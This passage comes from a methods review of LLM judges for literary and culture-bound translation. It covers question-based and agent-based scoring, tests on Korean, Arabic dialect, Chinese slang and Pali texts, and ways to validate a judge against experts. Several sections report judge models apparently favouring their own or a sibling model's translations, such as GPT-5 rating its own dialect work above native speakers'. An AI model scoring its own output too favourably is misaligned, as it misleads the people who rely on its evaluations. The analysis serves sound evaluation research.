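Before the main test, the researchers tried several models and four published methods of marking errors, including GEMBA-MQM, on a selection of the texts, so they didn't simply pick a bad prompt.

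The judge first received each text as a whole. It marked only one to six errors in each machine translation, while the professionals marked about 18, and none of the errors it marked matched theirs. Domhan and Zhu had already found that judges mark fewer errors in longer inputs, but these texts were only about 150 words long.

The judge reported more errors when it assessed one sentence at a time, but some of these were false. Literary translators sometimes move a phrase into the next sentence, and the judge then reported an omission in one sentence and an addition in the other. Gerrits and colleagues added the neighbouring sentences to the prompt and told the judge not to penalise such moves, which reduced the false errors but did not eliminate them. If human translators move phrases more often than GPT-4o does, the remaining false errors would count mostly against the human translators.

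Models that reason before answering did better than other models, which sometimes marked words that weren't in the translation. Among the reasoning models, GPT-5.2 gave the best results, while Gemini 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet marked errors erratically. More reasoning effort helped up to the "high" setting, but the next level cost much more for similar results. These trials used selected texts and weren't systematic, so they suggest that GPT-5.2 was a sensible choice but aren't a proper comparison of judges.

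The final prompt never mentions that the text is literary, which is a serious weakness. It describes the judge as an annotator of "machine translation quality" and instructs it to focus on "objective errors, not preferences". These instructions would suit a user manual better than a poem. A prompt that explained why a translator might depart from the source could have led the judge to report fewer false errors, although Zhang and colleagues' literary prompt barely helped GPT-4o mini.

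Missing instructions can't explain all of the errors, though. The separate prompt for creative shifts defined them in detail, including changes made for the target culture, and GPT-5.2 still missed most of those in the human translations. A better test would use a judge designed for literature from the start.

### Who marked the translations

The professionals' marks are not a neutral standard either. Only one translator marked the errors in each version. Nobody marked their own work, but in eight of the nine combinations, the person who had written the human translation also marked GPT-4o's. Translators who have already worked out their own solutions may judge different ones more harshly, which could have raised the number of errors marked in the machine translations.

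The translators' previous work on the texts probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the doctoral students, who labelled creative shifts separately, also found the human translations much more creative. Repeating the study with translators who had never worked on the texts would show how much this matters.

OpenAI made both the judge, GPT-5.2, and the model that produced the machine translations, GPT-4o. GPT-5.2 may therefore have favoured GPT-4o's style, a form of self-preference, or it may favour literal translations whoever writes them. The study used only one judge, so it can't separate these two explanations. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* notes that studies of literary translation by LLMs rarely check for self-preference, and *Puns Lost in Translation* (2026) describes the evidence for a wider bias toward AI-generated text as mixed.

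Using a judge from another company would help, although both judges could still favor literal translation. Adding literal translations written by people and free ones written by other models would be more informative. If the judge scored the literal versions higher regardless of who wrote them, self-preference would be an unlikely explanation.

### Are the machine translations really worse?

If machine translations of literature are now as good as human ones, a judge that scores them equally is right. The 2025 WMT contest provides some evidence that they are as good. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reports human evaluators' scores for literary translations in 13 language pairs that also had a human reference translation. In eight of those pairs, the best system scored higher than the human translation.

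This comparison favours the machines because it sets the best of about 18 systems against a single human translation. One of them is likely to score well by luck, and the winner differs from one language to the next. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best system overall, beat the human translation in only five of the 13 pairs and lost in the other eight, once by 0.1 points.

Gerrits and colleagues object that the texts were fan fiction, which has different conventions from published literature. But only the English source, two chapters of a story from the website Archive of Our Own, was fan fiction. The Japanese source was two short stories by Yamamoto Shūgorō, published in 1938 and 1942. The human translation of these stories into Chinese did score better than Gemini's, but only narrowly, with an average penalty of 3.6 points compared with 3.9.

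The scoring method is a bigger problem. The annotators used ESA or MQM, which both involve marking errors, and Kocmi and colleagues acknowledge that this may reward translations that are technically correct but don't capture the author's voice. They also say their reference translations may not have received as much editing as a published book.

The choice of raters may matter too. In LitEval-Corpus, the human translation beat every system in four of the six language pairs rated by professional translators or linguists, but in only one of the seven rated by a paid online crowd or a university team that included students. The pattern is only suggestive, because the systems were also weaker in some of the languages that the professionals rated, such as Icelandic and Estonian.

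In a smaller check in the same study, a researcher with translation experience marked both errors and exceptionally idiomatic passages in English–Serbian translations of 40 documents from all text types. The idiomatic passages made up about 4% of the words in the human translations and 3.5% in Gemini's. GemTrans, a mid-ranked system, had the most, at 5.7%. An error count can therefore undervalue machine translations as well as human ones.

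*AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) reports that readers still prefer human translations, and notes that most evaluations miss the experience of sustained reading because they use short passages. Gerrits and colleagues' 150-word extracts have the same limitation. If a narrator's voice slips a little in every paragraph, the change may be noticeable only after a chapter, and neither an LLM judge nor a professional could detect it in a single page.

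### When experts disagree

Literary experts don't always agree, which limits how accurately a judge can be tested against them. Neither LitEval-Corpus nor the study of creativity measured how often two professionals mark the same errors in the same literary translation. Without that figure, it is hard to say how bad the judge's 28.3% is, since a second professional would also have missed some of the errors the first one marked, and marked others.

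The closest evidence on rater agreement comes from less experienced raters. In LitEval-Corpus, two students' ratings of the overall quality of the same translations had a Kendall's tau of 0.49. On a smaller sample, agreement on which words were wrong had a kappa of 0.37 between two students and 0.29 between a student and a professional. At WMT, about 40 professional translators and linguists scored a common set of English–Japanese translations covering all text types, and the average correlation between their scores was only 0.28.

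This disagreement comes from carelessness, differences in strictness, and real differences in taste. Averaging over more raters reduces the effect of carelessness and strictness, but it also hides the differences in taste. Suppose every expert gives translation A 70, while half give translation B 95 and the other half give it 45. Both average 70, but B is a daring version that some readers will love and others will hate. A judge that gives both translations 70 matches the averages perfectly, but a publisher can't see this difference from its scores.

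Agreement rates can also make a judge look better than it is. If a share $p$ of experts prefer A to B, two experts chosen at random agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. If $p$ is above one half, a judge that always picks the majority's favourite agrees with a random expert with probability $p$. With $p = 0.7$, the experts agree with each other 58% of the time and with the judge 70% of the time. The judge seems to outperform the experts, although it never sides with the 30% who prefer B.

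For questions of taste, an LLM judge should be compared with the whole range of expert opinion. If seven experts out of ten prefer translation A, a good judge should favour A, but not with certainty, and its explanation should mention why the other three preferred translation B. For questions of fact, such as which floor a character lives on, one expert who knows the answer should outweigh any number who don't. A test set should keep the two kinds of question apart. Otherwise, a judge that marks down the phrase "tacitly had to agree" could be counted as wrong when it may only have sided with a minority of experts.

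## Can a judge be designed for literary and culture-bound text?

A judge designed for literature prefers good human translations much more often than a general judge does, but still far less often than professional translators do. Judges of culture-bound text do best when they only have to check whether a translation conveys a particular meaning. They do worse on tone, style and the relationships between speakers, even when given a human translation for comparison.

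### Questions from translators

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) designed *LiTransProQA* to let a judge reward good solutions. It replaces the error count with questions translators might ask about their own drafts. The researchers collected 45 questions from textbooks, research, blogs and interviews, and seven professional literary translators rated the importance of each on a five-point scale. The researchers also tested all 45 on a small development set, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, before cutting the list to 25.

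The researchers dropped two questions because the translators rated them low, and 13 because GPT-4o mini gave nearly the same answer for every translation. These 13 included five of the eight questions the translators had rated highest. One asks whether the translation preserves irony, symbolism and other literary devices, and the model answered "maybe" 91% of the time. Another asks whether the translator has avoided literal translations of idioms and set phrases that would confuse readers, and the model answered "yes" 96% of the time. The final list therefore depends on whether GPT-4o mini's answers varied between translations, as well as on what translators value.

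The researchers removed the last five questions because the model too often answered "no" or "maybe" for human translations. Some were poor questions anyway, such as whether the translator had replaced Harvard with a Chinese university. But removing questions on which human translations score badly also makes the human translation more likely to win. This advantage would carry over even though the researchers tested the judge on different paragraphs.

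The prompt gives the judge the role of a professional literary translator and asks for "yes", "no" or "maybe" to each question, without explanations. These count as 1, 0 and 0.5. The score is an average weighted by the translators' ratings:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i a_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $a_i$ is the answer to question $i$ and $w_i$ is its average rating. The table uses shortened versions of four of the real questions, with their real weights and invented answers for two translations.

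| Question | Weight | Translation A | Translation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are names, terms and slang consistent? | 5.00 | yes (1) | no (0) |
| Does the narrative voice match the original? | 4.86 | maybe (0.5) | maybe (0.5) |
| Do idioms and humour keep their effect? | 4.57 | no (0) | yes (1) |
| Is the cultural mood the same? | 4.00 | yes (1) | yes (1) |

The weights add up to 18.43. Translation A scores (5.00 + 2.43 + 4.00)/18.43 = 0.620, and B scores (2.43 + 4.57 + 4.00)/18.43 = 0.597. Without weights, both would score 0.625.

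Because the weights only range from 4 to 5, they can do little more than break ties like this one. The number of questions on each subject affects the total score more. Six of the 25 questions concern tone and the author's voice, and only two concern consistency. Consistency therefore contributes about 8% of the total score, although the only question to get a perfect rating was about consistency.

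### What the questions gained

Zhang and colleagues tested the judge on three sets of literary translations. They compared its scores with students' error scores in LitEval-Corpus, people's choices between pairs of machine translations in LiteraryTran, and similar choices in PAR3 by writers and editors who read only the English. The table shows each evaluator's Kendall's tau with these human judgments, and how often it scored the published human translation above the machine ones. GEMBA-MQM and LiTransProQA both used GPT-4o mini.

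| Evaluator | LitEval-Corpus, tau | Human preferred | LiteraryTran, tau | Human preferred | PAR3, tau | Human preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.561 | 6.1% | 0.269 | 11.8% | −0.014 | 14.7% |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.400 | 26.7% | 0.171 | 26.0% | 0.344 | 29.3% |
| LiTransProQA | 0.605 | 41.4% | 0.304 | 42.4% | 0.390 | 50.0% |

On LitEval-Corpus, the same model preferred the human translation nearly seven times as often when it answered the questions as when it listed errors, but correlation rose by only 0.044. With the questions, the model's preference rate was close to that of the students' error scores, which favoured the human translation 45.3% of the time, but far below that of professionals, who favoured it in about 90% of cases.

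This test compared the human version with translations from four strong systems, including GPT-4o and DeepL, so a random choice among the five would favour the human version 20% of the time. In the other two sets, the machine translations came from the far weaker GPT-3.5 and Google Translate, but the judge preferred the human version no more than half the time.

The translators' weights account for little of the gain. The judge preferred the human version in LitEval-Corpus 41.4% of the time with the weights and 38.7% without them. In one published example, a human translation and a GPT-3.5 translation tied at 4.4 without weights, while with them the human translation scored 3.99 and the GPT-3.5 translation 3.97. Random weights between 4 and 5 would also break ties, so comparing the translators' weights with random ones would show whether the translators' opinions matter.

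The questions about literary devices didn't clearly help either. Removing all four slightly raised the unweighted judge's preference for human translations in LiteraryTran, from 38.9% to 39.7%, though pairwise accuracy fell a little. Removing the five questions on general equivalence, such as whether the phrasing is natural, lowered the preference to 32.8%. The weighted judge did worse with more detailed instructions. When each question came with steps to follow, it preferred the human version in LitEval-Corpus only 27.0% of the time.

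Gerrits and colleagues tested LiTransProQA independently, with less favourable results. They ran it on the texts from their creativity study, in which professionals' marks had favoured the human version every time. For English–Catalan, it scored GPT-4o's versions at 21.2 and the human ones at 14.6. This result covers only three short texts, and Catalan was not among the languages in the original tests. But LiTransProQA favoured the human version in only 41% of cases on its developers' own test data, so it will often get such comparisons wrong.

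### A rubric and questions for each story

*A 2-step Framework for Automated Literary Translation Evaluation* (Shafayat, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) evaluates Korean translations of English short stories in two steps. In the first, an LLM uses a detailed rubric to score word choice, grammar, content and honorifics from 1 to 5. Korean verb endings depend on the speakers' status and relationship, so the wrong ending can make a clerk sound like a customer's close friend.

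The second step tests for qualities specific to the story. GPT-4o reads a passage with a summary of the story and writes questions that a good translation should satisfy. Another LLM then scores the translation on each question from 1 to 3. An expert checked 50 of the questions and found 44 very helpful.

Three experts in English and Korean literature scored 200 machine-translated paragraphs with the same rubric and answered 600 of the questions. The table shows how closely GPT-4o agreed with the experts, measured by Kendall's tau, and how closely the experts agreed with each other. GPT-4o also had a human reference translation.

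| What was scored | GPT-4o and experts | Between experts |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Word choice | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Grammar | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Honorifics | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Story-specific questions | 0.49 | 0.65 |

The judge nearly matched the experts on the first three criteria. This was somewhat easier because the translations varied widely in quality, from barely fluent Korean to good work by large models.

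GPT-4o, the judge, missed almost all the worst mistakes in honorifics. The experts gave the lowest score to about 30 paragraphs and largely agreed on which ones (an F1 of 0.79), but GPT-4o's F1 for that score was 0.07. The correlation of 0.51 doesn't reflect much of this failure because a large share of the sample was paragraphs without dialogue, which automatically got a 5.

The experts agreed fairly well when they answered the story-specific questions, so the difficulty seems to lie in the model's answers rather than in the questions. Step-by-step reasoning didn't generally help in either part, even with newer reasoning models.

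Shafayat and colleagues then had GPT-4o score published human translations of ten stories alongside machine versions, this time without references. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's translations averaged 99% for content and the human ones 83%. On the story-specific questions, Claude's translations scored 96% and the human ones 90%. To check these scores, one annotator compared the human and Claude versions of 50 paragraphs from a story whose human translation had scored especially badly. The annotator preferred the human version in 39 cases and Claude's in four.

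The judge was badly wrong on that story, where the researchers found that the human translator had often departed from the source to convey its nuances. Questions written specially for each story did not stop the judge from scoring this freer translation too low. Because the researchers picked the story for its low score, the comparison doesn't show how often the judge is wrong.

### What justifies the weights?

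*MAS-LitEval* gives each part of the evaluation to a separate agent, which is an LLM with its own task. One checks whether names and recurring terms stay consistent, another whether the narrative perspective matches the source, and the third compares tone, rhythm and style. Each gives a score from 0 to 1, and a coordinator combines them:

$$\text{score} = 0.3 \times \text{terminology} + 0.3 \times \text{narrative} + 0.4 \times \text{style}$$

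The only justification for these weights is an argument that style is central to literary translation, with citations to two earlier works. One of them, Freitag and colleagues' study of error marking, was about general machine translation, not literature.

Small changes in the weights can reverse a close result. Suppose one translation scores 0.95 for terminology, 0.90 for narrative and 0.70 for style, and a freer translation scores 0.80, 0.80 and 0.90. The freer one wins 0.840 to 0.835 with the published weights but loses 0.833 to 0.850 with equal weights.

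It would be better to estimate the weights from human ratings. Experts could rate whole translations, and a regression could find the combination of the three scores that best predicts their ratings. The weights would then need testing on different books, because the right balance for a minimalist novel may be wrong for a fantasy series with hundreds of invented names. Even a well-chosen weight has little effect if the score hardly varies. If the style agent gives every translation about 0.9, a weight of 0.4 will barely affect the ranking.

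The agents' scores have not been compared with human ratings, as the paper acknowledges. It tested the agents on six models' English translations of Korean excerpts from *The Little Prince* and *A Connecticut Yankee in King Arthur's Court*. The paper reports that the system outperformed traditional metrics, and contrasts its top score of 0.890 with a BLEU score of 0.28. But these scores are on different scales, and a metric isn't better because it gives higher scores.

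The three literary agents' combined scores also correlate at 0.93 with WMT-KIWI, a general learned metric. For each book, the two methods rank the six models in the same order, so using the literary agents did not change which model ranked first in this test.

### Proverbs

A proverb can have a standard equivalent in the target language, but a translator may also use different words to make the same point. Older metrics score these rewordings too low. *Proverbs Run in Pairs* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person with the face of a tiger and the heart of a mouse. Replacing "face" with "look" and "mouse" with "rat" lowered the translation's COMET score from 93 to 82. "Discipline brings forth filial children" received a COMET score of 60 and a BLEU score of zero against the reference "Spare the rod and spoil the child".

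Wang and colleagues then tried GPT-4o mini as a judge of translated proverbs in film subtitles. They gave it two translations in random order, with the surrounding dialogue and a reference, and had it choose the better translation or a tie. Systems with higher COMET scores usually won more often, but a larger difference in COMET didn't always mean a higher win rate. They conclude that LLM judging can't fully solve the problems of the older metrics.

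That may be true, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. They had just shown that COMET is unreliable on proverbs, so a disagreement between COMET and the judge doesn't count against the judge. The two also measure different things. A system that is slightly better on every sentence wins every comparison with only a small lead in average score, while one that is much better on half the sentences and slightly worse on the rest has a larger lead but wins only half the time. Human verdicts on the same pairs would show whether the judge chose well.

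### Arabic dialects

*Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) tested translation between Modern Standard Arabic and the dialects of 13 countries. GPT-5 scored the translations from 1 to 5, with a separate score for register, meaning use of the right regional dialect. The table shows some of GPT-5's scores for translations into dialect. The first column of figures comes from a separate program that measures how far a text departs from Modern Standard Arabic.

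| Translator | Dialect level (0–1) | Register | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 4.65 | 4.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.67 | 4.51 | 4.19 |
| Native speakers | 0.61 | 4.26 | 3.86 |
| ALLaM-7B | 0.46 | 3.02 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10 | 1.51 | 2.35 |
| Hala-9B | 0.06 | 1.06 | 1.76 |

GPT-5 gave very low register scores to Qwen3-8B and Hala-9B, which had written mostly in Modern Standard Arabic. It did better than the LLM judges in the 2025 WMT data, which gave high scores to translations in the wrong variety. A separate register score may have helped, although GPT-5 is also a stronger model than the judges in Apple's study.

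The top of the table is harder to believe, because GPT-5 rated its own translations above those by native speakers for their use of dialect, even though other native speakers had checked the human translations. Self-preference can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5 also rated Gemini's translations above the human ones. The human translators were told to write natural speech and avoid literal translation, so GPT-5 may have marked them down for translating freely. The researchers also admit that some of the human translations still sound like translations, so a few low scores may be fair.

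Al Kautsar and colleagues compared the judge's scores with those of human raters on samples from Morocco, Egypt, Lebanon and the United Arab Emirates. The average difference was mostly under one point, but it was larger for Qwen3-8B than for GPT-5 or ALLaM-7B, which could distort the models' ranking. The comparison covered only meaning and fluency, so it did not test whether people would agree with the judge's register scores.

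### Chinese internet slang

The best result for culture-bound text comes from Chouxiang, a Chinese internet slang in which writers replace words with emojis or with characters that sound or look similar. For example, *zhǔ bō* (streamer) becomes *zhǔ bāo*. In *Exploring the Capability Boundaries of LLMs in Mastering of Chinese Chouxiang Language*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) had 14 models turn such sentences into standard Chinese. DeepSeek-V3.2 judged each answer against a human reference, giving 2 points if the core meaning and key terms matched, 1 for a partial match and 0 if the meaning was lost.

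On a sample of 150 items, the judge's agreement with human experts was typically between 0.8 and 0.9, measured by quadratic weighted kappa. This measure gives a two-point disagreement four times the weight of a one-point disagreement.

Most items may have been easy to score. DeepSeek's own translations got full marks 44.9% of the time and averaged 49.4% of the available points, so about 9% got a partial score and 46% got zero. With so few partial scores, the judge was mostly deciding whether a translation conveyed the meaning of the slang at all.

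DeepSeek also came first in the translation ranking that it judged, ahead of Doubao-Seed-1.8 (44.8%) and GPT-5.2 (44.1%). In a multiple-choice test of the same slang, which needed no judge, it chose the right meaning only 75% of the time, compared with 94% for Doubao and 82% for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek may be better at translating slang than at choosing between meanings, but Lin and colleagues would need a second judge to rule out self-preference. Its lead was under five points, so a small bias could explain it even though DeepSeek's judgments agreed closely with people's.

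### What separates the successes from the failures?

The slang judge had three advantages. Most sentences had a definite meaning to recover, the judge had a reference, and it scored only whether the meaning matched. The Korean study helps separate the effects of these advantages because the same judge scored the same paragraphs on several criteria, with the same references and experts.

GPT-4o was almost as good as the experts at judging content but much worse at judging honorifics, even with a reference. The experts agreed closely on which honorifics were badly wrong, so having a definite answer doesn't seem to be enough either. Honorifics were harder because the judge has to work out how the characters are related and what form of speech that requires. A translation can convey every fact in a sentence and still use the wrong form.

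In that study, references helped slightly with the rubric scores, especially for honorifics, but the models often answered the story-specific questions better without them. Yuan and colleagues also found only small gains from references for cultural terms in novels. References probably help more with slang, because a judge that doesn't understand the sentence has no other way to know what it means.

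Rerunning the judge on the same 150 slang items without the references would show how much the references contribute. In a second test, with the references restored, the judge and the experts could score whether each translation keeps the joke or the insult. If agreement between the judge and the experts stayed high without references but fell when they scored tone, the choice of criterion would matter more than the reference.

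## How can a judge be tested before its scores are used?

The simplest way to test a judge is to have it score translations that experts have already rated, but most researchers who use LLM judges skip this step. About 100 passages are often enough to show whether a judge is worth using, provided the raters suit the text and the test matches the decision the scores will support.

### How often researchers check their judges

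In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), Yang, Feldhus and colleagues analysed 3,334 conference papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. Of these, 679 used an LLM judge, and 254 of the 679 (37.4%) compared it with human ratings. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite this study when they write that fewer than 8% of language-generation studies that use an LLM judge validate it against human judgment. But the study's 7.6% figure is a share of all 3,334 papers, about 80% of which had no judge to validate.

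The correct figure is still low. Another 179 papers had both a judge and human ratings but never compared them, although about three-quarters of these used both to measure at least one of the same qualities. These counts are approximate because an LLM decided which papers made a comparison, and researchers agreed with it on 88.9% of a sample of 90. Translation researchers often have no human ratings to compare a judge with, since only 26% of their papers included any human evaluation.

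*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) looked at one annual conference's papers on generating long texts. The share that used both LLM judges and people to rate the same qualities rose from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025, so there is no clear sign of steady improvement.

Researchers who check their judges may not do so in the languages where the judges are more likely to fail. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveyed 33 papers and found that 23 compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one language. Eight reported no check, and three of those used a judge on text in languages with little data, including Nepali and Yorùbá. One team built a judge for conversations in five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English, where judges are least likely to fail.

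### Planning the test

Testing a judge starts with deciding what its scores are for, because a judge that is good enough for one decision can be useless for another.

| Decision | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Choose between two translation systems | how often the judge agrees with experts about systems of similar quality |
| Choose the best of several translations of a passage | how often the judge ranks translations of the same passage correctly |
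| Publish some translations without review | how many bad translations the judge accepts, and how many good ones it rejects |
| Decide what reviewers read first | the share of serious errors in the part they have time to read |

The sample should come from the same genre and language as the texts the judge will score later. At least two experts should rate every passage, since a single set of ratings doesn't show how much experts disagree. If the judge will score several qualities, each should be checked separately. In 70 papers that Yang and colleagues read closely, judges' scores agreed moderately well with people's on overall quality, but the median correlations for fluency and coherence were about 0.4 or lower.

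A judge's test result can depend on which human raters it is compared with. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge, Qwen2.5 32B, with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. The judge's correlation with three experts was between 0.43 and 0.61, depending on which aspect of the summaries was rated. Its correlation with five crowdworkers was between 0.03 and 0.07.

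Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at more than 0.6 with the average of the other four, so the ratings weren't random and would have passed a consistency check. But the crowdworkers' ratings hardly differed between the 16 systems that wrote the summaries, whereas the experts' ratings did differ. Anyone who wants to compare systems should therefore check that the human ratings distinguish them.

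Raters should also work independently. The experts in that dataset rated the summaries twice, and in the second round they could see one another's earlier scores. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71, but some of the increase may have come from experts moving towards their colleagues' scores.

Every judge model should be tested with every candidate prompt, because the best prompt for one model may work poorly for another. Each combination should be run several times on at least some passages. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google recommends such repeat runs in its October 2026 guidance on auditing judges and treats large swings in the score as a sign of an ambiguous rubric. Google also recommends measuring chance-corrected agreement with experts.

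The guidance suggests running at least two models on the same output and using their consensus to spot declining quality without immediate human review. This can reveal a problem when the models disagree, but not when they make the same error.

The test should also include a cheap baseline, such as chrF or the length of the translation. If the baseline matches the experts as well as the judge does, there is little reason to pay for the judge. Results should appear separately for each genre and language, because a judge with a good average can still fail on poetry or in Yorùbá.

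### Pairs with a known order

Some tests need no expert ratings. A team can take a professional translation, damage a copy of it, and check whether the judge scores the original higher. Because the two texts are otherwise identical, there is little doubt about which is better. Comparing a human translation with a machine translation leaves more doubt, because the machine translation may occasionally be better.

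The damage should include the kinds of mistake that matter for the decision. Suppose that a professional translation contains the sentence "She had not forgiven him, and the house knew it." These are some invented variants:

| Variant | What changed | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| She had forgiven him, and the house knew it. | meaning reversed | much lower |
| She had not forgiven him. | half the sentence missing | lower |
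| She had not forgiven him, and everyone who lived there was aware of this. | image and rhythm lost | lower |
| She hadn't forgiven him, and the house knew it. | harmless contraction | about the same |

The last row is a control. A judge that lowers the score on this row too may be reacting to any change, so its success on the other rows would be weaker evidence. For a judge that compares two texts directly, each pair should be shown in both orders.

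A judge may catch the reversed meaning every time and still miss the lost image, so the results for different kinds of damage should be kept separate. Passing this test is also weaker evidence than agreement with experts, because deliberate damage tends to be cruder than the mistakes a good translation system makes, and the pairs don't show whether the judge can recognise an unusual but excellent solution.

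### The alternative annotator test

A judge's correlation with experts doesn't provide a threshold for deciding whether the judge is good enough to use. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a yes-or-no test based on whether the judge matches the other raters at least as well as the person it would replace. The test needs at least three human raters and typically 50 to 100 items.

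Suppose that experts A, B and C give a translation 80, 70 and 60, and the judge gives it 72. The test leaves out each expert in turn and measures how far the expert and the judge are from the other two. For numerical scores, the distance is the square root of the average squared difference. With C left out, the judge is 8 points from A and 2 from B, so its distance is

$$\sqrt{\frac{8^2+2^2}{2}} \approx 5.8.$$

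| Expert left out | Judge's distance from the other two | Expert's distance from the other two | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.6 | 15.8 | judge |
| B | 10.2 | 10.0 | expert |
| C | 5.8 | 15.8 | judge |

The same comparison is then repeated for every passage. For each expert, a passage counts as +1 if the expert was closer, −1 if the judge was closer and 0 for a tie. If $\bar d$ is the average of these values over $n$ passages and $s$ is their standard deviation, the test statistic is

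$$t = \frac{\bar d - \varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the judge being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. A sufficiently negative $t$ means that the judge is not worse than the expert by more than the allowance. These are invented results for 100 passages, with an allowance of 0.2:

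| Expert left out | Judge closer | Expert closer | Tie | $\bar d$ | $t$ | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 44 | 8 | −0.04 | −2.49 | 0.007 |
| B | 42 | 50 | 8 | 0.08 | −1.25 | 0.11 |
| C | 52 | 40 | 8 | −0.12 | −3.35 | <0.001 |

Correcting for running several related tests makes each one harder to pass. The judge still passes against experts A and C, and two out of three is enough because it needs to pass against at least half of the experts.

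The result depends heavily on the allowance, and at 0.1 this judge would fail against all three. The recommended values let a judge fall further behind experts than behind crowdworkers, because experts cost more. That makes sense for saving money, but a publisher that cares mainly about quality might choose a smaller allowance.

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets, none of which contained ratings of translations. On nine of them, at least one LLM passed with at least one prompting method. Adding four worked examples to the prompt usually helped, while step-by-step reasoning often made the results worse.

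Calderon and colleagues also calculate how often a judge is at least as close to the other raters as a randomly chosen human is, but a judge can score well on this measure even when its ratings correlate weakly with theirs. On the expert ratings of summaries that Narayanan used, the small model Mistral 7B scored 0.62 and GPT-4o only 0.48, yet Mistral's correlation with the experts was 0.12, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to the uneven spread of ratings. When most texts get similar ratings, a judge can stay close to the raters by giving nearly every text the same score. Translations often get similar high scores too, so a team should publish the correlation alongside the test result.

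A judge can also pass because the raters were careless, so the agreement between the raters belongs in the results as well.

The test requires the same people to rate all the items, which is often impractical for a publisher whose readers each take a few books. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws at least three human ratings for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks whether agreement across all the items falls. It repeats this many times with different random draws. The default setting allows disagreement to grow by up to 10%, so if the human ratings have an alpha of 0.50, replacing one rating per item may lower it to 0.45. The judge passes only if the increase in disagreement stays within this limit in at least 95% of the draws.

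Omar and colleagues tested 18 LLMs on 20 datasets and found that about 100 items were often enough to test a judge. With the default prompt, the judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. With each judge's best of five prompting techniques, they passed in 95. Some of that increase could be luck, since trying five techniques gives a judge five chances to pass.

Both tests compare the judge with a typical rater. Omar and colleagues warn that an LLM can pass without agreeing with a smaller group of raters. This matters for literature because experts often differ in taste.

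### Checking 3,000 machine labels against 500 human ones

Expert ratings are scarce for some languages, so one option is to have LLMs label most of the sample and a person check part of it. Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, did this for English translations from Pali, the classical language of the Theravada Buddhist canon.

Three models translated 15,493 passages. Metzger took 3,000 of the translations, deliberately including many likely to contain errors. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled each one as valid, a minor error or a major error, using a published English translation as a reference, and the majority vote set the final label. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, then labelled 500 of the same translations, most chosen to test difficult cases.

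| Label | Metzger | LLM panel | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 310 | 213 | 208 |
| Minor error | 99 | 170 | 69 |
| Major error | 91 | 117 | 85 |

The panel and Metzger gave the same label 72.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.56. The panel found 85 of the 91 translations that Metzger considered major errors, and it missed only five of the 190 with any error. But it reported errors in 102 translations that Metzger considered valid. By the panel's labels, 57% of the sample contained errors, compared with 38% by Metzger's. The panel is therefore useful for finding translations to review but poor at estimating how many are wrong.

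Metzger also tested a judge that had no reference translation. The same three models scored each translation from 0 to 100 with a GEMBA prompt, and Metzger averaged their scores. The results below show how often a translation with a major error got a worse score than one without. Guessing would give 0.50. The weaker panel used models similar to the translators, and no model scored its own work.

| Judges | Against the LLM panel's labels | Against Metzger's labels |
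|---|---|---|
| Stronger panel | 0.970 | 0.924 |
| Weaker panel | 0.885 | 0.789 |

The stronger panel's 0.970 is inflated because the same models supplied both the scores and the labels. Its 0.924 against human labels is better evidence, and still very good. The drop doesn't measure the inflation exactly, because the 500 translations with human labels included more difficult cases than the full 3,000. Comparing the scores with both sets of labels on the same 500 would separate the two effects.

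Reviewing the 10% of translations with the worst scores found 81.6% of the major errors in the set of 3,000, but only 47.3% in the human-labelled set. The second figure is lower largely because the human-labelled set had 91 major errors and 10% of it was just 50 translations. Even a perfect judge could have found no more than 50 of those errors, or 55%, and this judge found 43.

The main weakness is that Metzger, who designed the study, was also the only person to label the 500 translations, so nobody knows how often another reader of Pali would give the same labels. Metzger may have overlooked slips in some of the 102 disputed translations, and the models may have rejected legitimate readings in others. Metzger acknowledges that the lines between a valid variation, a minor error and a major error depend partly on judgment. A second expert could label 100 of the translations without seeing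 Metzger's labels, which would show how far to trust the rest.

### A worked example for a literary prize

All the numbers in this example are invented. A prize for translated literature receives 400 entries, both novels and poetry. The organisers want to know whether an LLM judge can decide which entries the readers see first. They would also like to reject the lower-scoring half without having anyone read it.

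They set their standards before seeing any results. The judge may set the reading order only if its correlation with the experts is above 0.40 even at the lower end of the confidence interval. It may reject entries only if it rejects no more than one in ten of those the experts would shortlist, again allowing for uncertainty.

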